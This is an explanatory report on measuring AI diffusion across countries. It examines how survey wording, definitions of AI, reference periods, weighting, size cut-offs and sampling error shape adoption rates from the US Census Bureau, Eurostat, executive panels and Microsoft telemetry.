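# Measuring AI diffusion across countries reliably enough for forecasting

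## What does it mean to say that a country uses AI?

AI diffusion is the spread of AI use through a population of people or firms over time. Statistical offices, central banks, pollsters and technology companies all try to track it, mostly with an adoption rate. This is the share of a stated population that meets a stated test of using AI in a stated period. Governments compare their own rate with other countries' rates, economists look for a link between adoption and productivity, and forecasters project future rates from past ones.

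The highest published rate of AI use for a country can be several times the lowest, as it is for the US. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compare AI use in Europe and the US in *Mind the Gap*. They take their US firm figures from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the US Census Bureau's biweekly survey of firms, and their worker figures from their own survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, adds a survey of business executives. Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, the usage records that software automatically sends to its maker. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports Microsoft's US figure for the second quarter of 2026 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

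| US rate | When | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Early 2025 | Firms that used AI in producing goods or services in the last two weeks | Bick and colleagues |
| 17% | November 2025 | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Bick and colleagues |
| 43% | January–February 2026 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Bick and colleagues |
| 78% | November 2025 | Share of the workforce in firms whose executives report AI use | Allen |
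| 33% | Second quarter of 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product | IT之家 |

All five could be correct at once, because no two of them count the same thing.

### Six choices behind every rate

An adoption rate is a weighted share, which statisticians write as

p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here i indexes the people or firms in the data, yᵢ is 1 if i meets the test for using AI and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight given to i. Anyone who publishes a rate has made six choices about this formula. The unit determines what each i represents, and the population determines which units belong in the sum. What counts as AI, what counts as use and the reference period (the stretch of time a question covers) determine when yᵢ is 1. The sixth choice is the weights.

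Readers can easily miss whether a figure for AI use describes individuals or households. In a Census Bureau survey, 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) first reports this as 57% of Americans having used AI tools, and gives the household wording a few lines later. Under the household measure, a grandmother who has never opened a chatbot counts as a user if her grandson lives with her and uses one for homework.

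Surveys of AI use cover different populations. Bick and colleagues surveyed people aged 18 to 67 (up to 63 in France) who had been at work in the previous week, so their 43% excludes retired and unemployed people, whom a poll of all adults would include. The BTOS covers employers of every size, whereas EU-ICT-Firm, the annual survey of firms' technology use that Eurostat coordinates, covers only those with at least 10 employees. According to Allen, about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so more than half of the businesses behind the US rate would be too small for the European survey.

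Adoption figures depend on what counts as AI. In the executive survey in the table, the figure for the same month was 78% for AI of any kind and 54% for large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A broad definition includes machine learning and voice recognition, which firms have used for years. Lists of technologies also go out of date. Until Eurostat added image, video and audio generation to its list in 2025, a firm that used AI only for those purposes could count as a non-adopter.

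Use is the vaguest of the six. The Census Bureau's change in wording from "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions" separates the 7% from most of the 17%. Bick and colleagues ask workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A respondent who reads the AI-written summary at the top of a page of search results may not think of it as using AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound.

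A longer reference period can raise the measured rate of AI use but never lower it, because anyone who used AI in the last week also used it in the last three months. The reference period is two weeks in the BTOS and three months in EU-ICT-HH, Eurostat's annual survey of households and individuals. The size of the effect depends on how many people use AI only occasionally. Allen reports that in November 2025, 40.7% of US workers said they used generative AI for work, and 35.2% had done so at least once in the previous week.

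Weights matter because a small share of firms employs most workers. In the US, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and account for 56.2% of employment. If all of them used AI and no smaller firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% with every firm counted equally and 56.2% with firms weighted by their number of workers. Actual adoption is less concentrated in large firms, and the executive survey's sample already leans towards them, so dropping the weights there only lowers the rate from 78% to 69%.

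### Adoption and intensity

Diffusion is a process, and an adoption rate measures how far it has gone at one point in time. Neither term covers intensity of use, which is how often or for how long adopters use AI.

The share of workers who use AI is much larger than the share of working hours spent using it. Bick and colleagues asked AI users on how many days of the past week they had used it and for roughly how long each day, then converted the answers into minutes (counting "1-4 hours", for instance, as 150 minutes). By this estimate, American workers spent 5.2% of their total working hours using AI, although 43% of them were adopters. If adopters work about the same hours as everyone else, they used AI for about 12% of their working time, or about five hours in a 40-hour week.

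Intensity also changes the comparison between countries. The British adoption rate was 36.3%, and the American rate was 18% higher. But the American share of working hours was roughly double the British one. The two measures therefore give quite different impressions of which economy AI was likely to affect more, and by how much.

Intensity is no easier to measure than adoption. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, based on a February 2026 survey, reports that 51% of adults don't use chatbots at all and 24% use them every day. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that 8% used AI on at least six days a week in March and 19% did in August. February and March are too close together for real change to explain a threefold difference. Pew offered answers that describe a habit, such as "about once a day",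 and a person who uses a chatbot every working day might choose that one. If asked to count days, the same person would answer five and fall below Edelman's six-day threshold. This is a guess, but it would explain some of the gap.

Published reports sometimes confuse adoption with intensity of use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) states that "intensity of use" rose among the leading economies, but its evidence is the number of economies in which more than 30% of working-age people use AI. That number measures adoption, and it would stay the same if every user in those countries spent twice as many hours using AI.

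### Sampling error and bias

A survey that questions only part of a population is subject to sampling error, the chance difference between the sample and the population. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a particular answer, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), so halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. In March 2026 Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI and reported a margin of 2.2 percentage points, which matches the formula when p is one half.

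A sample with unequal weights is less informative than an equally weighted sample of the same size. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) corrects for this with an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. If half of the respondents had three times the weight of the other half, 2,015 interviews would be as informative as about 1,612 equally weighted ones. Epoch AI can use this method with some confidence because its poll uses a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

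Bias is an error in one direction that does not shrink as more people take part. Bick and colleagues drew their respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up online to take surveys. They weighted the answers to match each country's workforce on age, education and other known traits. But people who join online panels may also be more at ease with new software than others of the same age and education, and weighting on those traits would not correct for that. Ten times as many respondents would give the same bias with a smaller margin of error, which is arguably worse because the figure would look more trustworthy. Bick and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and point out that the American survey they modelled theirs on found a rate of ChatGPT use close to that in a survey that sampled addresses at random.

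For the figures in the opening table, sampling error mostly matters less than how the question is asked. The BTOS received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. At a rate of 17% or 18%, the simple formula gives a margin of about half a percentage point. When the Census Bureau changed its question that November, the rate went from about 10% to 17%.

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it captures what its users take it to capture. The old BTOS question seems to have been fairly reliable. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen notes that the adoption rate matched those plans by the end of June. The problem was validity, because people read the rate as an estimate of AI use by firms. It was a poor estimate of that, though a reasonable one of AI use in production. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring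 AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), several early papers took the low BTOS rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and treated the much higher rates of use among workers as a puzzle.

### Level, rank, trend and gap

A forecaster may want four things from adoption data. A country's level is its adoption rate at a given time. Its rank is its place among countries ordered by that rate. Its trend is the change in its adoption rate over time. Its gap is the difference between its rate and another country's.

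Different readers need different measures. Allen writes for researchers and policymakers who want to know whether AI will raise productivity and whether the huge investments in it can last, so the level of use matters a good deal to them. Bick and colleagues focus on the gap in use between the US and Europe because they want to know whether AI will widen the existing US lead in productivity. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes Microsoft's estimates of the level for a general audience and warns that those for Russia, Iran and parts of China are less certain.

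Newspapers tend to emphasize how countries rank in AI adoption. Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, reported South Korea's rank, its adoption rate (40.6%) and the rate's rise over the quarter (3.5 points), all from Microsoft's estimates. Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, emphasized the country's growing lead over Singapore and the world average. The American trade press was gloomier, as in MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The US rank had stalled at 21st, although the country's adoption rate rose from 31.3% to 33.0% that quarter.

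An error can ruin one of the four without affecting another. Suppose the true adoption rate rises from 40% to 50% in Arland and from 30% to 36% in Borland, two invented countries.

| | Arland, year 1 | Arland, year 2 | Borland, year 1 | Borland, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| A narrow question misses half the users in both countries | 20% | 25% | 15% | 18% |
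| Borland's sample overstates use by 15 points | 40% | 50% | 45% | 51% |
| A wider question in year 2 adds 10 points in both countries | 40% | 60% | 30% | 46% |

The narrow question gets every level wrong and halves the gap in percentage points, but the ranking and each country's percentage growth (a quarter in Arland, a fifth in Borland) are right. Borland's bad sample reverses the ranking in both years, but its trend, a rise of six points, is still correct. With the wider question, the ranking and gap are right in both years, but the trend is badly wrong. Arland seems to have gained 20 points when it gained 10. Statisticians call a jump like this, which comes from a change of question or method, a series break.

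One measure in real data, the share of firms that use AI for production, is close to the narrow question. Bick and colleagues found that in Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times as large. Across countries, the two shares have a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The production figure would therefore be far too low as an estimate of the level of AI use, but it would rank countries roughly correctly, with some closely ranked countries in the wrong order.

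Surveys also often change their questions, and some changes are easy to miss. In October 2026 Epoch AI began a monthly series of polls in which the scale for days of use stops at "5 or more days", so it cannot continue the earlier series on people who use AI at least six days a week.

Sampling error also affects some of the four more than others. A trend or a gap is the difference between two estimates, so it carries the error of both. If two polls each have a margin of error of 2.2 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 3.1. Bick and colleagues found that between mid-2025 and early 2026 the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 points in the US and by between 0.1 and 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy, which they describe as a divergence. They had roughly 5,000 respondents per country in the first round and 3,000 in the second, so chance alone could shift each of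 those changes by about two points either way, before any allowance for weighting. The US rise is probably real, but samples of this size are too small to show whether AI use at work grew at all in Germany, France or Italy. The widening of the gap between the US and any one of those countries is close to the smallest change they can detect.

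## How much does the wording of the question change the share of firms using AI?

Whether American or European firms appear to use more AI depends on which survey questions one compares. In early 2025, 7% of US firms said they used AI in producing goods or services, against 4% of firms in the European Union. But Eurostat's headline rate for the same months was 20%, because it counts AI used for any business purpose. Comparing that with the US headline rate of 7% would suggest that European firms were almost three times as likely to use AI as American ones, although surveys of workers at the time showed higher use in the US.

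### The American and European questions

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked employers in the BTOS whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The question listed machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition in brackets as examples. Firms could answer yes, no or "do not know". In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions" and kept the examples.

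Eurostat's question in EU-ICT-Firm is "Does your enterprise use any of the following AI technologies?" Bick and colleagues reproduce the 2025 list, which has eight items:

- analysing written language (text mining)
- converting speech into a form that machines can read
- generating text, speech or program code
- identifying objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
- automating workflows or helping with decisions
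- moving machines autonomously, as in robots, drones and self-driving vehicles
- generating pictures, video or audio (new in 2025)

A firm that ticks at least one item counts as an adopter. Only adopters are then asked what they use AI for, with a list of seven business functions such as marketing, logistics and accounting. The function closest to the old American wording is "production or service processes". Eurostat's examples for it are mostly industrial, such as predicting when machines need maintenance, finding defects in products and using robots for assembly.

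| | BTOS until November 2025 | BTOS from November 2025 | EU-ICT-Firm in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Producing goods or services | Any business function | Any |
| Description of AI | General term with four examples | General term with four examples | Eight technologies to tick |
| Reference period | Last two weeks | Last two weeks | None (asks about present use) |
| Rate | 7% in early 2025, 10% in October | 17% in November | 20% in early 2025 |

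The 2025 European survey reached 157,000 firms. More than 35% of firms used at least one of the technologies in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and fewer than 10% did in Cyprus, Greece, Bulgaria, Poland, Turkey and Romania. The EU-wide rate was 8% in 2021, about the same in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. National rates also diverged between 2021 and 2025, with their standard deviation rising from 4.9 to 10.0 percentage points.

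US surveys listed specific AI technologies before they used a single question about AI. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) studied early adopters using the 2018 Annual Business Survey, which covered five technologies: automated guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing and voice recognition. Three of the five appeared again in 2023 in the BTOS question, but only as examples of what the Bureau means by AI, which a busy owner can skip.

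The UK's Office for National Statistics also used a general question in its 2023 Management and Expectations Survey, which asked firms with at least 10 employees whether they used AI technologies. Bick and colleagues plot the British rate on the same chart as the EU rates and note that the wording differs. If a list gets more yes answers than a general question, as the American evidence suggests, the chart will show the UK further behind its neighbours than it was.

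### Why the Census Bureau changed its question

The U.S. Census Bureau tested new questions with businesses before it changed the old one. Its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) is a draft script for these tests. The interviewer watches a respondent work through the questionnaire, then asks how they arrived at each answer. For the AI question, the interviewer also asks what the respondent understands "Artificial Intelligence" to mean and which period they had in mind.

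The draft asks about AI use twice. The first question is close to the old wording and asks about AI used in producing goods or providing services in January. The second lists 14 business functions, from finance to legal compliance, and asks in which of them the business used AI over the last six months. Respondents skip the follow-up questions only if they report no AI use in either question. The designers evidently expected some businesses to answer no to the first question and then report using AI in a function such as marketing in the second.

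The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) finished two rounds of tests on June 20, 2025, and announced the new wording that December. According to Bick and colleagues, the announcement suggests that the Bureau always meant the original question to capture wider use. But the expert feedback and test results that the announcement cites fit a narrower reading, in which firms that used AI only for other purposes answered no. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives drafting emails as an example of what the old wording left out.

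The old series began at 3.7% in September 2023, as the economist Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*, and took two years to reach about 10%. The first survey with the new wording, which covered November 3 to 16, 2025, gave 17.3%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the new series rising to 24.6% by early October 2026, or about 0.3 points per survey. At that pace a seven-point rise takes most of a year, so very little of the jump from 10% to 17.3% can be real growth.

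The new wording raised rates by different proportions in different groups of firms, so no single multiplier converts old rates to new ones, even within one country. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, compared the September and November surveys and found that the gap between the two measures varies by industry. It also varies by firm size. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, plotted both series by number of employees. Among firms with at least 250, about 12% reported using AI in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026, two and a half times the earlier rate. The rate for all firms rose from about 10% to 18%.

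### From 7% to 34%

Bick and colleagues nonetheless had good reason to look for a multiplier, because they wanted to compare the US with Europe in early 2025, when the Census Bureau still asked only about AI use in production. European firms report both AI use in production and use for any purpose, so the European data show how the two are related.

According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, Europe's two rates differ fivefold because only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production processes. More of them use it for marketing and sales (35%), the organization of business processes (31%) and accounting (23%).

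Bick and colleagues estimated the share of US firms using AI for any purpose from the share using it for production, based on the relationship between the two rates across European countries. With a production rate of 7%, they estimated an any-purpose rate of 34%, almost the same as the Dutch rate. By October 2025 the US production rate had reached 10%, from which the St. Louis Fed projects an any-purpose rate of 45.4%. Both estimates are between 4.5 and 5 times the production rate.

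The correlation of 0.86 between the two rates leaves a good deal of room for error in a single country. Its square is 0.74, so production use accounts for about three quarters of the variance in any-purpose use. With a standard deviation of 10.0 points between countries, the typical error for one country is

10.0 × √(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 5.1 points

A 95% range is about twice that on either side, so the 34% projection could be anywhere from roughly 24% to 44%. The 45.4% is even less certain, because there is no European data on any-purpose use at a production rate of 10%. The highest production rate in Europe is Sweden's, at 9%.

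When the Census Bureau then asked the wider question, 17.3% of firms said yes, about half the projected 34% and well below the bottom of the range. This comparison understates the projection's error, because the 34% was for early 2025 and adoption grew during the year. The October projection of 45.4% was 2.6 times the observed rate.

The same mismatch appears in the reverse calculation. If 21% of American firms with AI used it in production, as in the EU, a total rate of 17.3% would imply that 3.6% of all American firms did so, but the old question had been giving 10%.

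### Why the projection missed

Bick and colleagues consider several explanations for the gap between the projected and observed rates. One is that the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but this explains little of the gap. Excluding those firms lowers the early-2025 projection to 30.0% and raises the observed November rate to 19.4%.

Listing specific technologies probably matters much more. Between December 2023 and February 2024, the Census Bureau added a supplement to the BTOS that asked firms which of 18 AI technologies they had used in producing goods or services. It found that 8.8% of firms had used at least one, while only 5.0% said yes to the standard question at the same time. A list can remind respondents of AI they use, but it can also widen the definition of AI. The 18 items included biometrics, augmented reality and robotic process automation, and a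 manager who used one of these might not have thought of it as AI. The two rates don't show how much each effect contributed.

The supplement also covered six months, compared with the standard question's two weeks. The longer period must explain some of the difference in rates, but probably not much. The supplement's rate was three quarters higher than the standard one, while removing a one-week limit raised the rate for workers in the Federal Reserve figures by only about a sixth. A time limit should also matter less for firms than for workers, since a firm can answer yes if a single employee used AI once in the two weeks. For the same reason, asking about present use instead of the last two weeks probably raises Eurostat's rate only a little.

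If a list raised the new BTOS rate by the same proportion as it raised the old one, the new rate would rise from 17.3% to about 30%, closing a little under half of the gap to 45.4%.

The U.S. Census Bureau ran a second supplement from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). It asked about 15 business functions over the last six months, so it could have shown how much a list of functions adds to the rate from the new question. The St. Louis Fed reports that both supplements gave higher rates than the standard question. But the headline rate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the working paper on the second supplement, is 18%, almost the same as the standard question's 17.9% average over the same surveys. The 18% probably comes from the standard question, which would leave the effect of the list unknown.

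The rest of the shortfall may come from the 7% itself. The projection assumes that American firms took "producing goods or services" as narrowly as European firms take "production or service processes", but there is evidence that they didn't. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) lists marketing automation among the common uses, even though the first supplement asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. An advertising agency could correctly give that answer, but a plumbing company that gave it was presumably taking the phrase to mean the business in general. European firms have less reason to read the phrase that broadly, because marketing has its own box next to the one for production.

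The second supplement supports the same conclusion. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 poster by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that firms with AI were most likely to use it for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production was among the least likely functions. But if 10% of firms used AI in production when 17% used it for anything, nearly six in ten AI users were using it in production. The comparison is inexact because the supplement lists the provision of services separately from the production of goods. Still, no more than 41% of AI users used it for services, so counting both categories would probably not bring the share to six in ten.

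It seems that some American firms read the old question narrowly, as the Bureau's tests suggested, and others read it broadly. The 7% already included some firms that used AI only for marketing or administration, so multiplying it by nearly five to allow for such firms gave too high a figure.

Bick and colleagues were right that the old question missed a lot of AI use, but 34% and 45.4% are poor estimates of how much it missed. If American firms had been asked the European question in late 2025, a rate of around 30% seems plausible. That would put the US ahead of the EU average, though by much less than 45.4% would. The 30% guess depends on a single pair of figures from early 2024, when far fewer firms used AI and including a list in the question may have made more difference.

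The wording also bears on why workers seemed so far ahead of their employers in using AI. The St. Louis Fed calls the disconnect "mostly illusory" after allowing for the narrow question firms were asked. The any-purpose rates in Europe support this, but in the US the wider question raised the firm rate only to 17%, compared with 43% of workers. Weighting firms by employment closes more of the gap, giving a rate of 32% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

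Two surveys that both use lists can still disagree. The executive survey that found AI in use at 78% for the US also covered Germany, and its list is much like Eurostat's. Bick and colleagues compared the German answers item by item:

| Technology (Germany) | EU-ICT-Firm, early 2025 | Executive survey, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI | 26% | 65% |
| Generating text | 9% | 46% |
| Machine learning for data | 6% | 21% |
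| Recognizing images | 7% | 15% |
| Generating pictures or other media | 14% | 30% |

Text generation has the widest gap and perhaps the largest difference in wording. The executives saw "text generation using large language models", which anyone whose staff use ChatGPT should recognize. Eurostat's item combines written language, spoken language and programming code, and doesn't mention language models. Wording can't explain all the differences in the table, though. The executives answered almost a year later, and their answers were weighted by employment. They had also just answered a question about their own use of AI, which may have made them more likely to report use by the firm.

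### The eighth technology

Eurostat's series may have a break in 2025, when Eurostat added generating pictures, video and audio to the list of technologies. This was the second most common technology that year.

The size of the break depends on how many firms ticked only the new item, because firms that also ticked another item would have counted anyway. In 2025, 26% of German firms used at least one of the eight technologies, 14% used the new one, and 14% used text mining. The last two groups may overlap heavily. The text-mining firms would have counted as adopters on the old list, so at most 12% of German firms ticked only the new item, and the share could be close to zero. Germany's 2025 rate on the old list would therefore have been between 14% and 26%.

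That range is too wide to be much use. Eurostat and the national statistical offices could find the exact figure by recounting the 2025 answers without the new item, but outside researchers can't because they don't have access to individual firms' answers.

Much of the EU's rise from 14% to 20% may have been real. The rate had risen by about six points the year before, on the old list. Bick and colleagues also note that AI tools for images and sound improved greatly between early 2024 and early 2025. If few firms used these tools in early 2024, the old list missed few firms that year, and most of the firms that the new item brought in were new users. But this evidence doesn't show how much the new item added to the rate, and a forecaster who treats the six points as a single year's growth is assuming that it added nothing.

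### "Super Intelligence"

The new BTOS wording lasted less than a year. President Trump's Executive Order 14434 renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and since October 19, 2026, the Census Bureau has asked firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison noticed the change in the Bureau's latest data file.

The Bureau also changed the examples. The old ones were mostly names of techniques, such as natural language processing, while the new ones describe uses, such as marketing, coding, customer service and forecasting. Business owners may recognize these more easily, which would raise the share of firms that report using AI.

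So far the total has hardly moved. In Kent Applied's table, 24.6% of American employers said they used AI in the last survey before the change, followed by 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. At the earlier pace of 0.3 points per survey, the last figure would have been about 25.2%. The difference is well within sampling error, and consecutive surveys go to different firms. The two changes may have had little effect, or they may have cancelled each other out.

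However, IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that "do not know" answers rose to 13.9% after the renaming, though nobody has established that the new name is the cause. These answers lower the published rate, because the Bureau divides yes answers by all answers, including "do not know". If 25.0% of firms say yes and 13.9% don't know, the rate among firms that gave a definite answer is 29%. Even if every yes and no is correct, the share using AI could be anywhere from 25% to 39%, depending on how many of the unsure firms use it.

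## Which firms are counted, and who answers for them?

The same survey answers can give very different adoption rates, depending on how firms are weighted. Bonney and colleagues put AI adoption among American firms at 18%, but the rate rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

### Counting firms or counting workers

The employment-weighted rate and the firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm equally, are related by

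employment-weighted rate = firm-weighted rate + Cov(n, y) / n̄

where n is a firm's number of workers, n̄ is the average of n across firms, and y is 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it doesn't. If AI use has nothing to do with size, the covariance is zero and the two rates are equal. In practice large firms use AI more. In spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer.

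Suppose that in each of two invented countries, Corland and Dorland, 37% of large firms and 20% of small ones use AI. The countries have the same number of large firms, but Dorland has many more small ones.

| | Corland | Dorland |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms (1,000 workers each) | 100 | 100 |
| Small firms (10 workers each) | 1,900 | 9,900 |
| Firms using AI | 417 of 2,000 | 2,017 of 10,000 |
| Firm-weighted rate | 20.9% | 20.2% |
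| Workers in firms using AI | 40,800 of 119,000 | 56,800 of 199,000 |
| Employment-weighted rate | 34.3% | 28.5% |

Corland's firms look more inclined to use AI when the rate is weighted by employment, but a firm of a given size is equally likely to use it in either country. The firm-weighted rates are almost the same because at least 95% of firms in both countries are small.

A country's mix of firm sizes matters more when AI use rises more steeply with firm size. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, an OECD study of 15 mostly European countries, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) found that large firms were 5 to 37 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar small ones. If the gap were 37 points and 57% of large firms used AI, the employment-weighted rates would be 51% in Corland and 39% in Dorland.

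Employment weights suit questions about the workforce, but they can exaggerate how far AI has spread within it. A bank with 50,000 employees adds all of them to the total even if only one team uses a chatbot. Allen therefore treats the employment-weighted rate from the American executive survey as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work.

### Size cut-offs and missing sectors

Applying EU-ICT-Firm's cut-off of 10 employees to the American data raises the rate on the new BTOS question by about two points. But Bick and colleagues calculated that it lowers the early-2025 rate on the old question about production from 7.0% to 6.3%.

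This is because firms with one to four employees had above-average rates on the old question and below-average rates on the new one. Perhaps a two-person design studio that uses AI tends to use it for the designs themselves, while a large company also uses it in departments that the old question left out. Whatever the cause, there is no standard correction for a size cut-off, even within one country.

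The cut-off can also change the gap between countries. In Bick and colleagues' survey of workers, Americans were ahead of Europeans in AI use only in workplaces with more than 10 employees. A survey that leaves out the smallest firms will probably show a larger American lead than one that covers every employer.

Leaving out sectors usually matters less. EU-ICT-Firm excludes agriculture, mining and public services, and the European rates that Bick and colleagues use for 2025 also exclude finance. In the US, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in spring 2026, against 19.8% of all firms. If one American firm in 20 were in finance, dropping the sector would lower the national rate by only 0.7 points. The effect would presumably be larger in a financial center like Luxembourg, or if firms were weighted by employment, since banks can be very large.

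### The executive surveys

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, report much higher rates than the official surveys. They asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the panels in the US, the UK and Germany, and Macquarie University runs the one in Australia. The American panel is the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty*, which covers every sector except agriculture and government.

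In the US and the UK, recruiters telephone firms, confirm the executive's position and invite that person to join an online panel. The executives are not paid, which Yotzov and colleagues see as a strength because paid online surveys of specialized groups attract impostors. By one estimate, impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in such surveys.

Executives reported AI use at 78% of firms in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Australia may not really be last, because the other three rates are weighted by employment and the Australian one isn't. Weighting adds nine points to the American rate. If it did the same in Australia, the rate there would be about 68%, slightly above Germany's.

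Yotzov and colleagues validate the American and British panels by showing that the sales and employment growth reported by the panels' executives has tracked national statistics for about a decade. But they first adjusted the panel data to have the same mean and variance as the official series, so the match shows that the panels rise and fall with the economy. It is little evidence about whether 78% is the right level for AI use.

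### Why executives report so much more AI use

The executives' figure for Germany is 65%, compared with 26% in EU-ICT-Firm. Their figure for the US is 78%, compared with 32% in the BTOS, with employment weights in both cases. There are several possible explanations, some of which can be checked against published figures.

Weighting accounts for part of the German gap, because the executives' rate is weighted and the 26% counts all firms equally. If weighting adds nine points in Germany, as it does in the American panel, the executives' unweighted rate would be about 56%.

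The American panel also overrepresents large firms. In Allen's figures, 27% of the firms that answered the AI questions have at least 250 employees, compared with under 1% of all American firms. Employment weights don't necessarily fix this. If each responding firm is weighted only by its number of workers, large firms get extra influence from both the sample and the weights.

Still, the mix of firms can explain only a little of the gap. If firms in the American panel had used AI at the BTOS rates for their size in spring 2026 (assuming 19% for firms under 50 employees, roughly what the national rate implies), the panel's unweighted rate would have been about 28%. It was actually 69%. The British panel also suggests that firm size explains little. Its members come from firms with at least 10 employees, and about half have more than 100. AI use there rises by 3.22 points for each unit of the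 natural logarithm of employment, so a firm with 10 workers is only about seven points less likely to use AI than one with 100 (3.22 × ln 10 ≈ 7.4).

Sector mix doesn't make the explanation work either. Bonney and colleagues found employment-weighted rates of 60% to 70% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the sectors where AI use is concentrated. The executives' rate for the whole American economy is higher.

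Yotzov and colleagues suggest that executives know more about their firms' AI use than the people who fill in the BTOS, which doesn't specify who should answer. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Even if all of those firms did, the firm-weighted rate would rise only from 18% to 29%. This explanation could account for the rest of the gap only if a large share of the firms that answered no were wrong.

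Bick and colleagues point out that this explanation is even weaker for Germany. Eurostat asks for an ICT manager or, in smaller firms, the managing director or owner, and not someone who only handles accounting. In the British executive panel, 64% of respondents are finance directors, who seem unlikely to know more about their firm's software than the head of ICT.

The opening question about the executives' own use of AI may matter more. It gives Microsoft Copilot as an example, and about 72% of them say they use AI in a typical week. An executive who has just said this may feel odd reporting that the firm uses none.

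Personal use and firm use can differ. A Bank of Canada paper, *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, found in December 2025 that personal use was widespread among Canadian business leaders while operational adoption remained limited. Many of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also seem to have distinguished between the two, since only 41% said their firm used large language models to generate text. The effect of asking about personal use on the reported firm rate is unknown, and Bick and colleagues propose dropping that question to see how much the rate changes.

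Allen also suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Executives who are interested in AI may be more willing to join or stay in a panel that asks about new developments in business. Neither effect has a published estimate.

By a rough estimate, weighting and timing leave about 20 points of the 39-point German gap unexplained. Weighting may account for nine points. Timing may account for another 10, because the British panel's rate rose from 61% to 71% over a period similar to the one between the two German surveys.

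The American surveys took place at almost the same time, but only the survey of executives gave respondents a list of technologies to tick. In early 2024, adding such a list to the BTOS raised its AI use rate by three quarters. The same proportional increase would raise the employment-weighted BTOS rate from 32% to 56%, still 22 points below the rate in the executive survey.

These two remainders depend on borrowed figures, and their similarity may be a coincidence. But one would expect similar remainders if the cause were something the executive surveys share, such as the question order or the kind of person who joins. Among the possible explanations, the evidence is strongest for weighting, timing and the list of technologies, and weakest for better-informed respondents.

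The executive surveys may be more useful for measuring trends than levels. If the same kinds of executive answer the same questions in the same order each time, comparing one round with the next should cancel out much of the bias. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the AI questions twice a year.

### Consultancies and other business surveys

Other surveys of firms report widely varying rates of AI adoption. For the UK alone, Yotzov and colleagues list 9% in the official Management and Expectations Survey for 2023, 25% in a survey by the London School of Economics and the business group CBI in 2024, and 49% in an Institute of Directors survey in 2025. Growth in adoption explains some of the spread. But the 25% includes only firms that had made specific investments in AI, so it could exclude a firm whose staff used only free chatbots.

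The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2025 that 88% of organizations used AI in at least one business function, which is higher than the executives' rate in any of the four countries. Its 1,993 respondents came from 105 countries, an average of 19 per country, so the survey can't give reliable national rates for most of them. It is also unclear what population of firms the 88% describes, so it is safest to read the figure as applying to organizations whose staff answer McKinsey's surveys.

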